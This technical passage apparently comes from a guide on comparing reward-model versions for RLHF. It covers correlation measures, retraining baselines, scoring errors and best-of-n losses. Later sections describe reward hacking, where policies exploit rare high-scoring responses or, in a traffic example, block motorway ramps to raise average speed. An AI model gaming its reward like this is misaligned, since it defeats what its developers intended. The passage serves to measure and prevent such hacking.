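where ρ_between is the correlation of the prompts' mean scores. Suppose that 70% of each version's variance lies between prompts, that those parts correlate at 1.0, and that the within-prompt correlation is only 0.2. The pooled correlation is 0.7 · 1.0 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.76. Most people would call such versions similar, yet they order roughly 44% of response pairs differently, and chance alone would give 50%.

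The 70% between-prompt share is slightly above the highest estimates for real models. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated the share at 0.34 to 0.64 for six open reward models on HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human ratings. On the older HelpSteer collection, the share was 0.45 to 0.65 for eighteen reward models and judges. If both versions have a share of 0.65 and their prompt means match, the pooled correlation is 0.65 even when their preferences within prompts are unrelated.

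Pooling can also hide agreement. If the shares are the same and the prompt means are unrelated, a within-prompt correlation of 0.95 gives a pooled correlation of 0.33. This could happen between two runs of the same recipe, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain the offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained five 1.7-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry models that differed only in seed, and the between-prompt share on HelpSteer ranged from 0.56 to 0.81. For five models trained to predict the ratings themselves, which does constrain the offsets, the share ranged from 0.43 to 0.48.

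### When prompt offsets matter

Prompt offsets don't affect best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, but they affect training data filtering. Developers filter by keeping the highest-scoring responses from a pool that covers many prompts, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt can cause all its responses to be kept.

The Poolwise protocol of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski evaluates this use. It selects a fixed share (30% in the main analysis) of a pool of scored responses with quality labels and reports the mean label of the selected responses. It repeats the selection in every bootstrap sample of prompts and reports within-prompt accuracy separately.

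Their main pool consists of 378 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, which annotators had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Random selection gives a mean rating of 2.83, selection by the six models' raw scores gives 3.20 to 3.33, and selection by the ratings themselves gives 3.73. They then centred the scores, subtracting each prompt's mean score over twelve other responses from two small language models. This left every within-prompt ranking as it was, but all six models selected worse responses:

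| Reward model | Trained on | Selected responses replaced | Change in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | pairs | 50% | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | pairs | 50% | −0.26 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | ratings | 31% | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | pairs | 38% | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | ratings | 28% | −0.13 |
| RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA | ratings | 23% | −0.07 |

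For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, centring removed about three quarters of the gain over random selection. The responses that centring added to the selection had a mean rating of 2.65, and those it removed had a mean of 3.31. The two Skywork models lost the most, which is surprising because their pairwise training puts no constraint on the offsets. Apparently the offsets carry information about quality anyway. Across prompts, the models' mean scores correlated with the mean human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58, or at 0.22 to 0.31 when the two means came from different responses.

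Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a matched training experiment to test whether a developer can improve the offsets deliberately. For one prompt, the squared error between scores and ratings is the sum of an error within the prompt and the squared gap between the mean score and the mean rating (the mean term). They trained Qwen3 models with the correct mean ratings, with mean ratings shuffled across prompts, and without the mean term, using five seeds each. On 1,123 held-out prompts, the 1.7B models with correct means selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those without the mean term and 0.111 points higher than those with shuffled means. At 0.6B the gains were 0.095 and 0.122, respectively, and all four differences were positive in every seed. The models without the mean term had the best within-prompt accuracy at both sizes (76.1% against 75.3% for correct means at 1.7B), so a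 developer who chose between these versions by this usual measure would pick the worse data filter.

It is unclear whether this matters for the final policy. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned a 1.7B model on data filtered by either raw or centred scores. They found no difference between the resulting policies, but the test was too weak to show that the policies were equally good.

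For filtering across prompts, a developer should compare which responses the two versions select. The change in the mean quality of the selected responses equals the share replaced times the difference in mean quality between the responses entering and those leaving. For the first row of the table, this is 0.50 · (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

### From a correlation to a share of pairs

"The correlation is 0.95" is hard to picture. The share of pairs that two versions order alike is easier, and for normally distributed scores one follows from the other. Take two responses to one prompt, and let u and v be the gaps between their scores under A and B, each divided by its standard deviation. The gaps have the same correlation ρ as the centred scores, so

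$$v = \rho\,u + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;z$$

with z normal and independent of u. The point (u, z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The versions disagree about the pair when u and v have opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges of the plane, each with the angle arccos ρ. Together they take up arccos(ρ)/π of the full circle, and the rest is agreement:

$$P(\text{same order}) = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

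This formula gives 79.5% agreement on pair order at ρ = 0.8 and 89.9% at ρ = 0.95, so even at 0.95 the two versions order about one pair in ten differently. Inverting the formula gives ρ = cos(πd), where d is the share of pairs the versions order differently.

Real scores are only roughly normal, so both the correlation and the share of pairs that change order are worth measuring. If far fewer pairs change order than the formula predicts from the correlation, the disagreement is probably concentrated in a few responses with extreme scores. For example, the earlier version that rewards a rare flattering phrase has a correlation of 0.988, from which the formula predicts that 4.9% of pairs change order. But only pairs in which exactly one response contains the phrase can change order, and since one response in a thousand contains it, those pairs make up 0.2% of the total.

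### The retraining baseline

A new version that correlates with the old one at 0.88 may differ from it no more than a rerun with another seed would. Other kinds of models also show this disagreement, which *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) calls predictive multiplicity.

The most useful measurement for reward models comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who lost the weights of two sets of 1.7B models after scoring and retrained them from the logged configuration. The retrained models ordered 15 to 19% of within-prompt pairs differently from the originals. The conversion gives ρ ≈ 0.88 at 16%, and 0.83 to 0.89 over the whole range. These are small models trained on 6,667 pairs, so larger ones trained on more data may well be more stable.

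Little of this disagreement comes from the hardware or number format used for scoring. When the same authors rescored three models on another type of GPU and in a more precise number format, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher. If the correlation is as high within prompts, at most about 1% of pairs would change order.

Their experiment also shows how to use the baseline. The 1.7B model trained on preference pairs with shuffled mean ratings ordered 16.0% of pairs differently from the one trained with correct ratings, which is no more than retraining produces. Bradley–Terry models differed from the three kinds of regression model on 20 to 22% of pairs. That is more than retraining produces, but their training settings differed too.

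However, a difference within the baseline can still be real. Averaged over five seeds, the models with shuffled means were 1.6 percentage points less accurate within prompts, and they selected worse responses across prompts in every seed. Pair disagreement measures the size of a difference but not its direction, and five small shifts in the same direction are evidence of a change even if each is no larger than the noise.

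Other measurements of seed-to-seed variation exist, but none directly gives a within-prompt correlation. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward heads on about 50,000 preference pairs. The variance of the ten scores for the same response averaged more than 4. The gap between chosen and rejected responses also varied across heads, so the heads differed by more than constant offsets. However, a difference in scale alone would make the gaps vary, and these variances cannot be converted into a correlation without the spread of scores across responses. The ten heads also shared one frozen backbone, so the experiment does not measure any variation that retraining the backbone would add.

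In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), three Bradley–Terry models trained with different seeds were right on 74.3%, 74.9% and 74.6% of test pairs. Their average absolute score gap ranged from 1.45 to 1.57, a difference of 8%. With a KL penalty, swapping one seed for another would therefore change the pressure on the policy by about 8%, which the accuracies don't show. Accuracy is not always this stable. The five 1.7B Bradley–Terry models in *Poolwise* were trained on HelpSteer2, and their accuracy on HelpSteer ranged from 62.5% to 71.4%. A baseline from one recipe or test set may be badly wrong for another.

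The bootstrap interval from step 6 covers none of this variation. With 500 prompts, eight responses each, normal scores and ρ = 0.88, the standard error is about (1 − ρ²)/√3500 ≈ 0.004. The 95% interval would run from roughly 0.87 to 0.89, while retraining alone moved the correlation between 0.83 and 0.89. The interval describes how these two particular models would compare on other prompts, not how the two recipes compare. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) reports a case in which an interval from resampling queries alone supported the opposite conclusion from three seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is about language models, variation between training runs was about twice the usual sampling error.

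For a minimal baseline, the developer retrains the old recipe once to get A′, then compares the correlation between A and B with the correlation between A and A′. More runs allow a permutation test. With three runs of each recipe, the developer can measure how much more runs of the same recipe agree with each other than with runs of the other recipe, then repeat the calculation for every way of splitting the six runs into two groups of three. There are only ten such splits, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1, even if the recipes separate perfectly. With four runs of each, there are 35 splits and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03. Adding prompts doesn't lower these limits because, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes, prompts are repeated measurements within one trained model, not independent units.

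### Correcting for noise

If retraining noise lowers every correlation, one can estimate what the correlation would be without it. Treat each run's centred score as the average over all possible runs of its recipe plus a part that belongs to the single run. The correlation between two runs of recipe A, written ρ_AA′, is then the share of variance that the recipe determines. If the run-specific parts of A and B are independent, dividing out the noise gives the correlation between the two recipes' average preferences:

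$$\rho_{\text{recipes}} = \frac{\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{\rho_{AA'}\,\rho_{BB'}}}$$

This is Spearman's correction for attenuation. If A and B correlate at 0.80 and both recipes have a baseline of 0.88, the corrected correlation is 0.80/0.88 = 0.91. Changing the recipe did alter the average preferences, but the raw correlation overstates the effect.

The corrected correlation compares the recipes used to train the models. A policy, however, trains on one particular model, and it will exploit that model's run-specific errors as readily as anything else the model rewards. The developer should therefore use the uncorrected 0.80 to decide whether to replace A with B.

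Even for recipes, the correction is unreliable when the baseline is uncertain. If the true baseline could be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.89, the corrected value could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.96. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had the same problem with human ratings. The between-prompt share of HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings is 0.26 before correction. The corrected share was 0.32, 0.34, 0.42 or 0.55, depending on which of four reliability estimates they used.

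The correction also fails when the two versions share noise. If both continue from one reward-model checkpoint, or use the same seed and data order, their run-specific parts may be correlated. Shared error then accounts for some of the agreement between A and B, and the corrected value is too high, sometimes above 1. Independent runs avoid this. In a simulation in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a variance computed from a single noisy reference was too large by about the variance of the noise, while the covariance between independent references stayed close to the true value. The simulated data followed the assumed model exactly, so the result confirms the algebra but is little evidence about real reward models.

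### Finding out what changed

When the correlation is clearly below the baseline, the next step is to find out which responses the new version treats differently. Regress B's centred scores on A's:

$$\tilde B = s\,\tilde A + e$$

The slope s equals ρ times the ratio of B's standard deviation to A's, and the residual e accounts for a share 1 − ρ² of B's variance. In the earlier example with four responses, A's centred scores were −2, −1, 0 and 3, and B's were −1.5, −0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The slope is 5/14 ≈ 0.36, and the residuals are −0.79, −0.14, 1.50 and −0.57. The third response has the largest residual because B scores it 1.5 points higher than A's score predicts.

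With a few thousand residuals, the developer can test whether they correlate with features of the responses. Length is the obvious one to test first, followed by formatting (lists, headings, bold text) and whether the response is a refusal. The regression uses these features with each prompt's mean subtracted, and includes them all together because long responses also tend to have more formatting. Only prompts that the policy sometimes refuses and sometimes answers help estimate the effect of refusal.

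A less obvious feature is how predictable a response is to one language model compared with a panel of others, which *One Bias After Another* (2026) correlates with five reward models' scores on 4,800 responses. Correlating this feature with the residuals instead would show whether a new version has come to favour the style of a particular model, such as the one that wrote its training data.

Topic needs different treatment because it is a property of the prompt. The centred residuals for each prompt add up to zero, so the average residual for every topic is also zero. The versions can still agree less on some topics than on others. Computing the correlation separately for each topic can show this, as can letting the effect of length or refusal differ between topics. For example, a new version may score refusals higher only on medical questions.

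A's scores contain run-specific noise, which makes the slope in this regression too small, so part of what A and B have in common stays in the residual. If both versions reward length equally, the residual will still correlate with length. To account for this, the developer can run the same regression with the retrained A′ in place of B and look for effects that are larger for B than for A′. Without a retrained model, the developer can divide both versions' centred scores by their standard deviations and use the difference as the residual. The bias then cancels if the two versions are about equally noisy.

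Named features will rarely explain everything. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together accounted for only 31 to 42% of the six models' within-prompt variance on HelpSteer2. It therefore makes sense to also read the pairs with the largest disagreements. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) ranks reward models by having a judge decide such pairs. Five pairs for every two models gave nearly the same ranking as 100, while rankings from randomly chosen pairs varied much more from run to run. The three language models tested as judges agreed with human judgements on 92.5 to 94.5% of the pairs, so a developer can leave much of the reading to a language model. Pairs chosen this way show what the disagreements are about but not how common they are.

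### Scoring errors that look like a new version

Sometimes the versions differ only because the scoring code treated them differently. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* is an early account of this. A user had reported that one model's accuracy was 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0% with a batch size (the number of texts processed at once) of 1, 2 or 3, respectively. The investigation found several separate faults. One model based on DeBERTa gave five copies of the same text in one batch scores between −1.98 and −2.74.

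Texts in a batch have different lengths, so the software pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens on the left or right. Interconnects switched to left padding and turned off truncation, which together made the results more stable. In some models, however, left padding makes the output depend on the amount of padding. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and found that changing the padded width alone changed about 10% of the predicted labels. All the changes occurred in GPT-2-style models, which use left padding and learned absolute positions, so extra padding shifts every real token to a different position. Left padding changed no labels in Qwen3, which encodes positions by rotation.

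Truncation is more misleading because it affects only long responses. Interconnects found a tokenizer that cut off the end of long texts without adding the end-of-text token, where the model should compute its score. The model then scores an unfinished sentence. If this happens to only one version, the residuals will correlate with length, and the developer may mistake this for a change in how the new version judges long answers.

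Leaving out the end marker distorts scores regardless of text length. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski attached responses to random wrong prompts, which normally lowers the score of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 3.2 standard deviations. Without the end marker, the score dropped by only 0.5 standard deviations, so it barely depended on whether the response fit the prompt. Leaving out the start marker made almost no difference. In multi-turn conversations, keeping only the user's last message changed the final response's score by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across seventeen models.

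Accuracy may not reveal such errors. When Interconnects scored one model with the wrong chat template, the mean score of the chosen responses fell from 3.61 to 2.68, but accuracy rose only from 45.2% to 46.6%. According to the post, an unavoidable error of 1 to 3% can be expected in most accuracy results.

Number formats also add noise. Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit format that represents numbers between 4 and 8 in steps of about 0.03 and numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. A large offset is harmless in theory, but in bf16 it makes the scores coarser and creates ties. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on multiple-choice questions and found that raising the batch size from one to eight moved the answer scores by a median of 0.25 and at most 1.75. Repeating the same batch gave identical results, so running the code twice does not reveal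 the problem. Scoring in fp32, a 32-bit format, mostly removes this noise. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found no changed tokens in 32,640 generation steps in fp32, which took about twice the memory and compute.

The simplest safeguard is to score the old version twice, once with the code and settings used for its original scores and once with those used for the new version. The two sets of scores should correlate at 0.999 or higher within prompts. This check won't reveal errors that both pipelines share, such as a wrong template, so the developer should also reproduce a published benchmark result for a known model. In twelve such comparisons, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came within 1.0 percentage point of the published score each time, with a median gap of 0.35 points.

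## On which responses must two versions agree?

A correlation between two versions describes only the responses used to measure it. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.98 within prompts on responses from the current policy. If the developer trains the policy on B, the policy will move towards responses that B scores highly. The policy before this training may have produced such responses rarely or never, so they had little or no effect on the correlation, and A and B might agree on them completely or not at all.

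### How far training moves the policy

With a KL penalty, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^{r/β}, up to a constant. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that judging a reward model by its policy is a prediction problem in which a response's weight grows exponentially with its score. An error on a response that B scores highly therefore matters far more than the same error on an average one.

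If scores within a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, training to the optimum raises their mean by t = σ/β standard deviations and leaves their spread unchanged. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then t²/2. With σ = 1 and Meta's β of 0.01, t would be 100. Training stops long before that, but a penalty this weak does little to keep the policy near the responses on which the developer measured the correlation.

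Suppose the two versions' scores are jointly normal. If training the policy on B raises B's average score by t standard deviations, A's average rises by ρt standard deviations. The correlation on the new policy's responses is still ρ, so the developer could measure it on responses from either the old or the new policy. Real reward models' scores don't follow this pattern, so the correlation can depend on which responses the developer uses.

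### Equal accuracy, different preferences

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They trained models for medical imaging, language and other tasks, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models had nearly the same held-out accuracy but behaved differently on deliberately altered inputs. A flaw caused by the data alone should appear in every run.

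Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. For two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and replying as an assistant, they trained on preference pairs and added a small penalty on the sum of each pair's scores. This penalty discouraged large prompt offsets, so that average scores from different models were comparable.

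The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out summary pairs, which is the usual measure. The largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Eisenstein and colleagues then used one model to pick the best of n summaries and scored its pick with the other models. The table gives the results for the largest models. A gain is the average score of the pick minus the average score of a single random summary.

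| n | Gain by the picking model's own score | Gain by a model with the same pretraining seed | Gain by a model with another pretraining seed | Same pick, same pretraining seed | Same pick, other pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 86% | 78% |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 74% | 62% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.35 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 43% | 26% |

Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed much better than models that didn't, even though all had the same architecture and preference data. The gap persisted in larger models. A developer who moves to a new base model changes much more than the seed, so the disagreement could well be larger.

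During reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt after every 2,000 training steps and computed Spearman's ρ between pairs of reward models. The average correlation fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the two reward models had different pretraining seeds. The correlation can't fall like this if scores are jointly normal and the policy follows the formula above. Part of the fall may occur because a trained policy often writes more uniform responses, and when five summaries are nearly alike, small errors decide their order.

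Policies trained against reward models of different sizes responded differently to a weaker penalty. A larger T5 reward model scored the policies trained against the smaller ones. With a 220-million-parameter reward model, weakening the penalty from β = 0.5 to 0.1 raised the policy's score from −0.97 to −0.40, but weakening it further to β = 0.01 lowered the score to −1.78. With a 3-billion-parameter reward model, the score rose at both steps, from −0.74 to 0.79 and then to 1.73.

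Agreement doesn't prove quality either, because two versions can share a bias that comparing them won't reveal. In the preference data for the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were in list format. After reinforcement learning, the share was roughly 50% for policies trained with three of the five reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues examined, and for a policy trained on the average of all five.

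Later work has mostly tried to cope with this disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three responses with noisy scores. A policy fitted to the scores did worse than random choice in 39% of 1,000 trials. A response may score highly in one run by chance, and optimising against the scores favours such responses. When the researchers also used the variance of each score and penalised reliance on uncertain scores, the policy did worse than random choice in 0.15% of trials.

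### What best-of-n selection loses

In the table, the gain under a reward model with a different pretraining seed is 76% of the gain under the model that picked the responses, at every n from 2 to 64. When the two models share a pretraining seed, it is 89 or 90%. A short calculation shows why these percentages barely change with n.

If the two versions' scores, standardised within prompts, are jointly normal,

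$$\tilde A = \rho\,\tilde B + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;z$$

with z independent of B. Now let B choose the best of n responses. The choice depends only on B's scores, so z still averages zero for the chosen response. If the best of n is on average M_n standard deviations above the mean under B, it is ρM_n above the mean under A. Had A chosen, the gain would have been M_n, so

$$\text{loss} = (1-\rho)\,M_n$$

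For best-of-16, M_n is 1.77, so the loss at ρ = 0.98 is the 0.035 standard deviations mentioned earlier. At ρ = 0.88, roughly the retraining baseline for the small models in *Poolwise*, the loss is 0.21 standard deviations, or 12% of the gain.

The share of the gain that is kept is ρ for every n. This suggests correlations of about 0.76 and 0.89 for the models of Eisenstein and colleagues. The first row of the table can be used to check these values. At n = 2, the share of equal picks is the share of pairs that two models order alike, so the earlier conversion, ρ = cos(πd), applies and gives 0.77 and 0.90.

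Selecting more strongly barely changed the agreement here. Together with the close match, this makes it harder to attribute the best-of-n divergence to distribution shift, as Eisenstein and colleagues do. In their other model sizes and in the assistant task, the share for different pretraining seeds fell by less than four percentage points between the smallest and largest n. These models had equal accuracy but already ordered 22% of ordinary pairs differently. Best-of-n selection also stays much closer to the starting policy than reinforcement learning does. Its KL divergence from that policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats (units of KL divergence) for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64.

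By contrast, the share of prompts on which two versions pick the same response overstates their disagreement. Two models with different pretraining seeds pick different summaries for 60% of prompts when choosing the best of 16, but the two summaries are often nearly equally good.

The rule works even if the scores aren't normal, as long as A's average score rises linearly with B's score and the two score distributions have the same shape. It fails if the relationship isn't linear among the highest scores. Suppose A and B give identical scores to the lower 90% of responses, but B's scores for the top 10% are a random shuffle of A's. The correlation is still 0.983, and the versions order 99.5% of pairs alike. For best-of-16, the rule predicts a loss of 0.03 standard deviations, but the actual loss is 0.14, because a sample of 16 usually contains a response from the top 10%, and selecting by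 B's score amounts to choosing among those at random. For best-of-1,000, the rule predicts a loss of 0.05, but the actual loss is 1.5, nearly half the gain.

Reward models are also likely to be less reliable at high scores, because few training pairs consist of two excellent responses. Earlier work on Anthropic's assistants found reward models poorly calibrated in that range.

### When a correlated reward still gets hacked

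*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) includes this problem in its definition of a hackable proxy. A proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one, is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 on the states and actions that some base policy visits. An r-correlated proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition does not limit how much the two rewards can differ on states and actions that the base policy rarely visits.

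One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway ramps, so that the cars already on the motorway could drive fast while the others waited indefinitely.

A very high correlation does not prevent this. Suppose A and B agree on all ordinary responses, scoring half of them 1 and the other half −1. The exception is one response in a thousand, which B scores 5 and A scores −5. The correlation is still 0.95. The policy that maximises B always gives the rare response, so its average score under A is −5, compared with about 0 for the starting policy. The Mirage reward in the maze experiment is another example of this weakness.

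Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much improvement a correlation does guarantee. Write g_A and g_B for the improvement of a new policy over the base policy under each reward, in standard deviations on the base policy's responses. Then

$$g_A \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(g_B - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right] - 1$$

Like the KL divergence, χ² measures how far the new policy π has moved from the base policy π₀, but it gives much more weight to responses that are far more likely under π than under π₀.

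Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, asked what the worst true reward would be among all those with correlation r. Their answer gives a sharper bound:

$$g_A \;\ge\; r\,g_B - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g_B^2}$$

The result follows from splitting A into the part that B predicts and a remainder uncorrelated with B. The first part rises by r times B's improvement. Raising B uses g_B² of the policy's total movement χ². In the worst case, all of the other movement, χ² − g_B², lowers the remainder.

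This bound is easier to apply to two versions than in its original setting, because a developer with both reward models can measure r. Liu and colleagues didn't know the true reward, so they had to guess r and tried several values for each environment. The developer should first centre the scores within each prompt, which the original definition doesn't require. Centring leaves both improvements unchanged, since a policy cannot choose its prompts.

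For best-of-16 selection with r = 0.98, χ² is about 7.3 and g_B is 1.77. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees an improvement of 1.26 standard deviations under A, and the newer bound guarantees 1.33. The loss compared with selecting by A is therefore at most 0.44, about half of what the earlier worst-case bound allowed.

Reinforcement learning soon moves the policy too far for the guarantee to be useful. If scores are normally distributed and their mean shifts by t standard deviations, χ² is e^{t²} − 1. At t = 2, where the KL divergence is 2 nats, the guaranteed improvement under A is 0.56. At t = 2.5, where the divergence is 3.1 nats, the guaranteed improvement is −2.0, so the new policy could score much worse than the old one under A.

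The language-model experiment in Laidlaw and colleagues in effect compared two reward models, using a small one as the proxy and a larger one in place of the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training on the smaller model without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81 and with the best χ² penalty 16.94. The difference between the penalties is small compared with the variation across seeds for KL (0.27), and choosing the best penalty required the true reward.

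Liu and colleagues trained policies directly against the worst case and obtained better worst-case returns than the older method. Their derivation also shows that any such guarantee fails where the reference policy never goes, because the correlation does not constrain the reward there and the worst-case return has no lower bound. They had to exclude trajectories that went there from their worst-case averages and report separately how often they occurred.

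### Versions trained on successive policies

Developers often respond to this problem by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy's responses and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, the gold model, replaced human annotators. The reward models under study had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Each round produced preferences on 1,000 instructions, a new reward model trained from the same checkpoint as in earlier rounds, and a new policy.

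With the first reward model, the policy's gold score collapsed in the familiar way beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. With later reward models, and a policy restarted from the original checkpoint in each round, the gold score stayed positive at such divergences. The gap between the two models' average scores narrowed from round to round, although the gains levelled off after three rounds. Training on the data from all rounds together worked best. Some of that advantage must come from having four times as much data, but reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions were also clearly better than the first round's model.

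A low correlation between successive versions therefore needs careful interpretation. Version n+1 is trained on labels that version n lacked, for responses from the policy that was optimized against version n. If the two versions disagree on those responses, the new one may be correcting the old one, which is the purpose of retraining. Agreement should be near the retraining baseline on responses from the original policy, because both versions normally have training data for them. A clear drop there suggests that the new version has lost something the old one had learned, for example because the developer discarded the earlier data.

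Wolf and colleagues borrow the term "performatively stable" for a reward model that stays the same after a developer trains a policy against it, collects new data and retrains it. A developer can test for approximate stability by checking whether versions n and n+1 agree on policy n's responses as closely as two reruns of the same recipe would. Repeated retraining is not guaranteed to reach stability, because a small change in the reward can change the policy a great deal.

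Their own measure of disagreement can't be used to answer this question, because it ignores which response received which score. They standardise both models' scores and compute the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the two score distributions. In every round, the reward models' distance from the gold model grew again at high KL divergence. But if A scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and B scores them 3, 2 and 1, the two distributions are identical and the distance is zero.

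A reward model can also be corrected without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps the old pairs but retrains the reward model during the policy's training, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. The resulting versions share the same data, so one should look for differences between them on the current policy's responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model. The score of a fixed text can then change whenever the policy does, so anyone comparing versions has to state which policy checkpoint each one used.

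### Where to measure

The developer scores every set of responses the same way and changes only their source. The natural first choice is the old policy, from which training will start. If the versions disagree on its responses by more than the retraining baseline, there is little need to look further. The current policy comes next, if it has already been trained on A. Its responses show whether B agrees with A on the kinds of responses that A led the policy to produce. The developer should also report the standard deviation of the scores, because a low correlation may only reflect nearly identical responses.

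Each version's best-of-n picks show whether the disagreement gets worse towards the top, and they require no training. Sample N responses to each prompt, say 64, and sort them by B's score from lowest to highest. Let A_(i) be A's score for the response in position i. The average score under A of B's best-of-n pick is then

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\;A_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the response at position i ranks highest in a random subset of n responses, so one sample of N responses is enough to compute the result for every n up to N. Subtracting the average score under A of all N responses from this result, then dividing by the gain from A's own picks, gives a ratio that should be close to ρ. If the ratio falls as n grows, the versions disagree more about the best responses than about the rest.

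A new correlation computed across the picks is not comparable with the old one, because the picks all have high scores and a narrow range lowers any correlation. For jointly normal scores with ρ = 0.88, the correlation across best-of-16 picks is about 0.71, even though neither version has changed.

The developer should score each version's picks with the other version. A's scores for B's picks reveal habits that only B rewards, and B's scores for A's picks reveal what B has stopped rewarding. A rare phrase that only B rewards would turn up in B's picks and hardly ever in A's.

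Best-of-64 stays within 3.2 nats of the starting policy. To learn about responses further away, one has to train a policy that writes them. The old policy's responses can be given the weights e^{B/β} that training would give them, but these weights soon concentrate on a handful of responses. For normal scores, the effective number of responses shrinks by a factor of e^{t²}, so a sample of 4,000 has an effective size of about 73 at t = 2 and less than one at t = 3.

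The most direct test is to train one policy against A and another against B from the same starting point, with β adjusted for the difference in scale, and then score both policies with each version. A policy's gain under a version is its average score minus the starting policy's average score on the same prompts, which also removes the prompt offsets. If the policy trained on B achieves 95% of the gain under A that the policy trained on A does, switching from A to B loses 5% of the gain as measured by A. A policy trained on a rerun A′ provides the baseline, since reinforcement learning adds its own noise. The comparison should cover several values of the KL divergence, because in the experiment with the 220-million-parameter reward models, a developer who looked only at strong penalties would have missed the collapse.

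The developer hoped to avoid training policies by comparing reward models, so this test makes most sense with a small policy. Wolf and colleagues chose a small policy partly for this reason, citing an earlier finding that policy size didn't affect the shape of the overoptimisation curve. It is uncertain whether that finding holds for much larger policies and other tasks. A small policy may also miss an exploit that a more capable one would find.

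The developer needs a judge with different training to check whether either version is right, because both can be wrong even when cross-scores are high, and low cross-scores don't show which one is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen their preference data, and found more reward hacking with it than with their larger T5 reward model, which had the same training data as the models they were checking.

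### Searching for disagreement

Instead of waiting for a policy to stumble on a disagreement, a developer can search for one. The method in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, which came up earlier as a way to choose pairs for reading, first rescales each model's scores so that they run from 0 to 1. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to a prompt, it then computes

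$$\Big|\big[A(y_1)-A(y_2)\big]-\big[B(y_1)-B(y_2)\big]\Big|$$

and keeps the pairs with the largest values. The experiment used 1,000 prompts with five responses each, from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models form 45 combinations, and ten pairs for each gave 450 pairs for a language model to judge.

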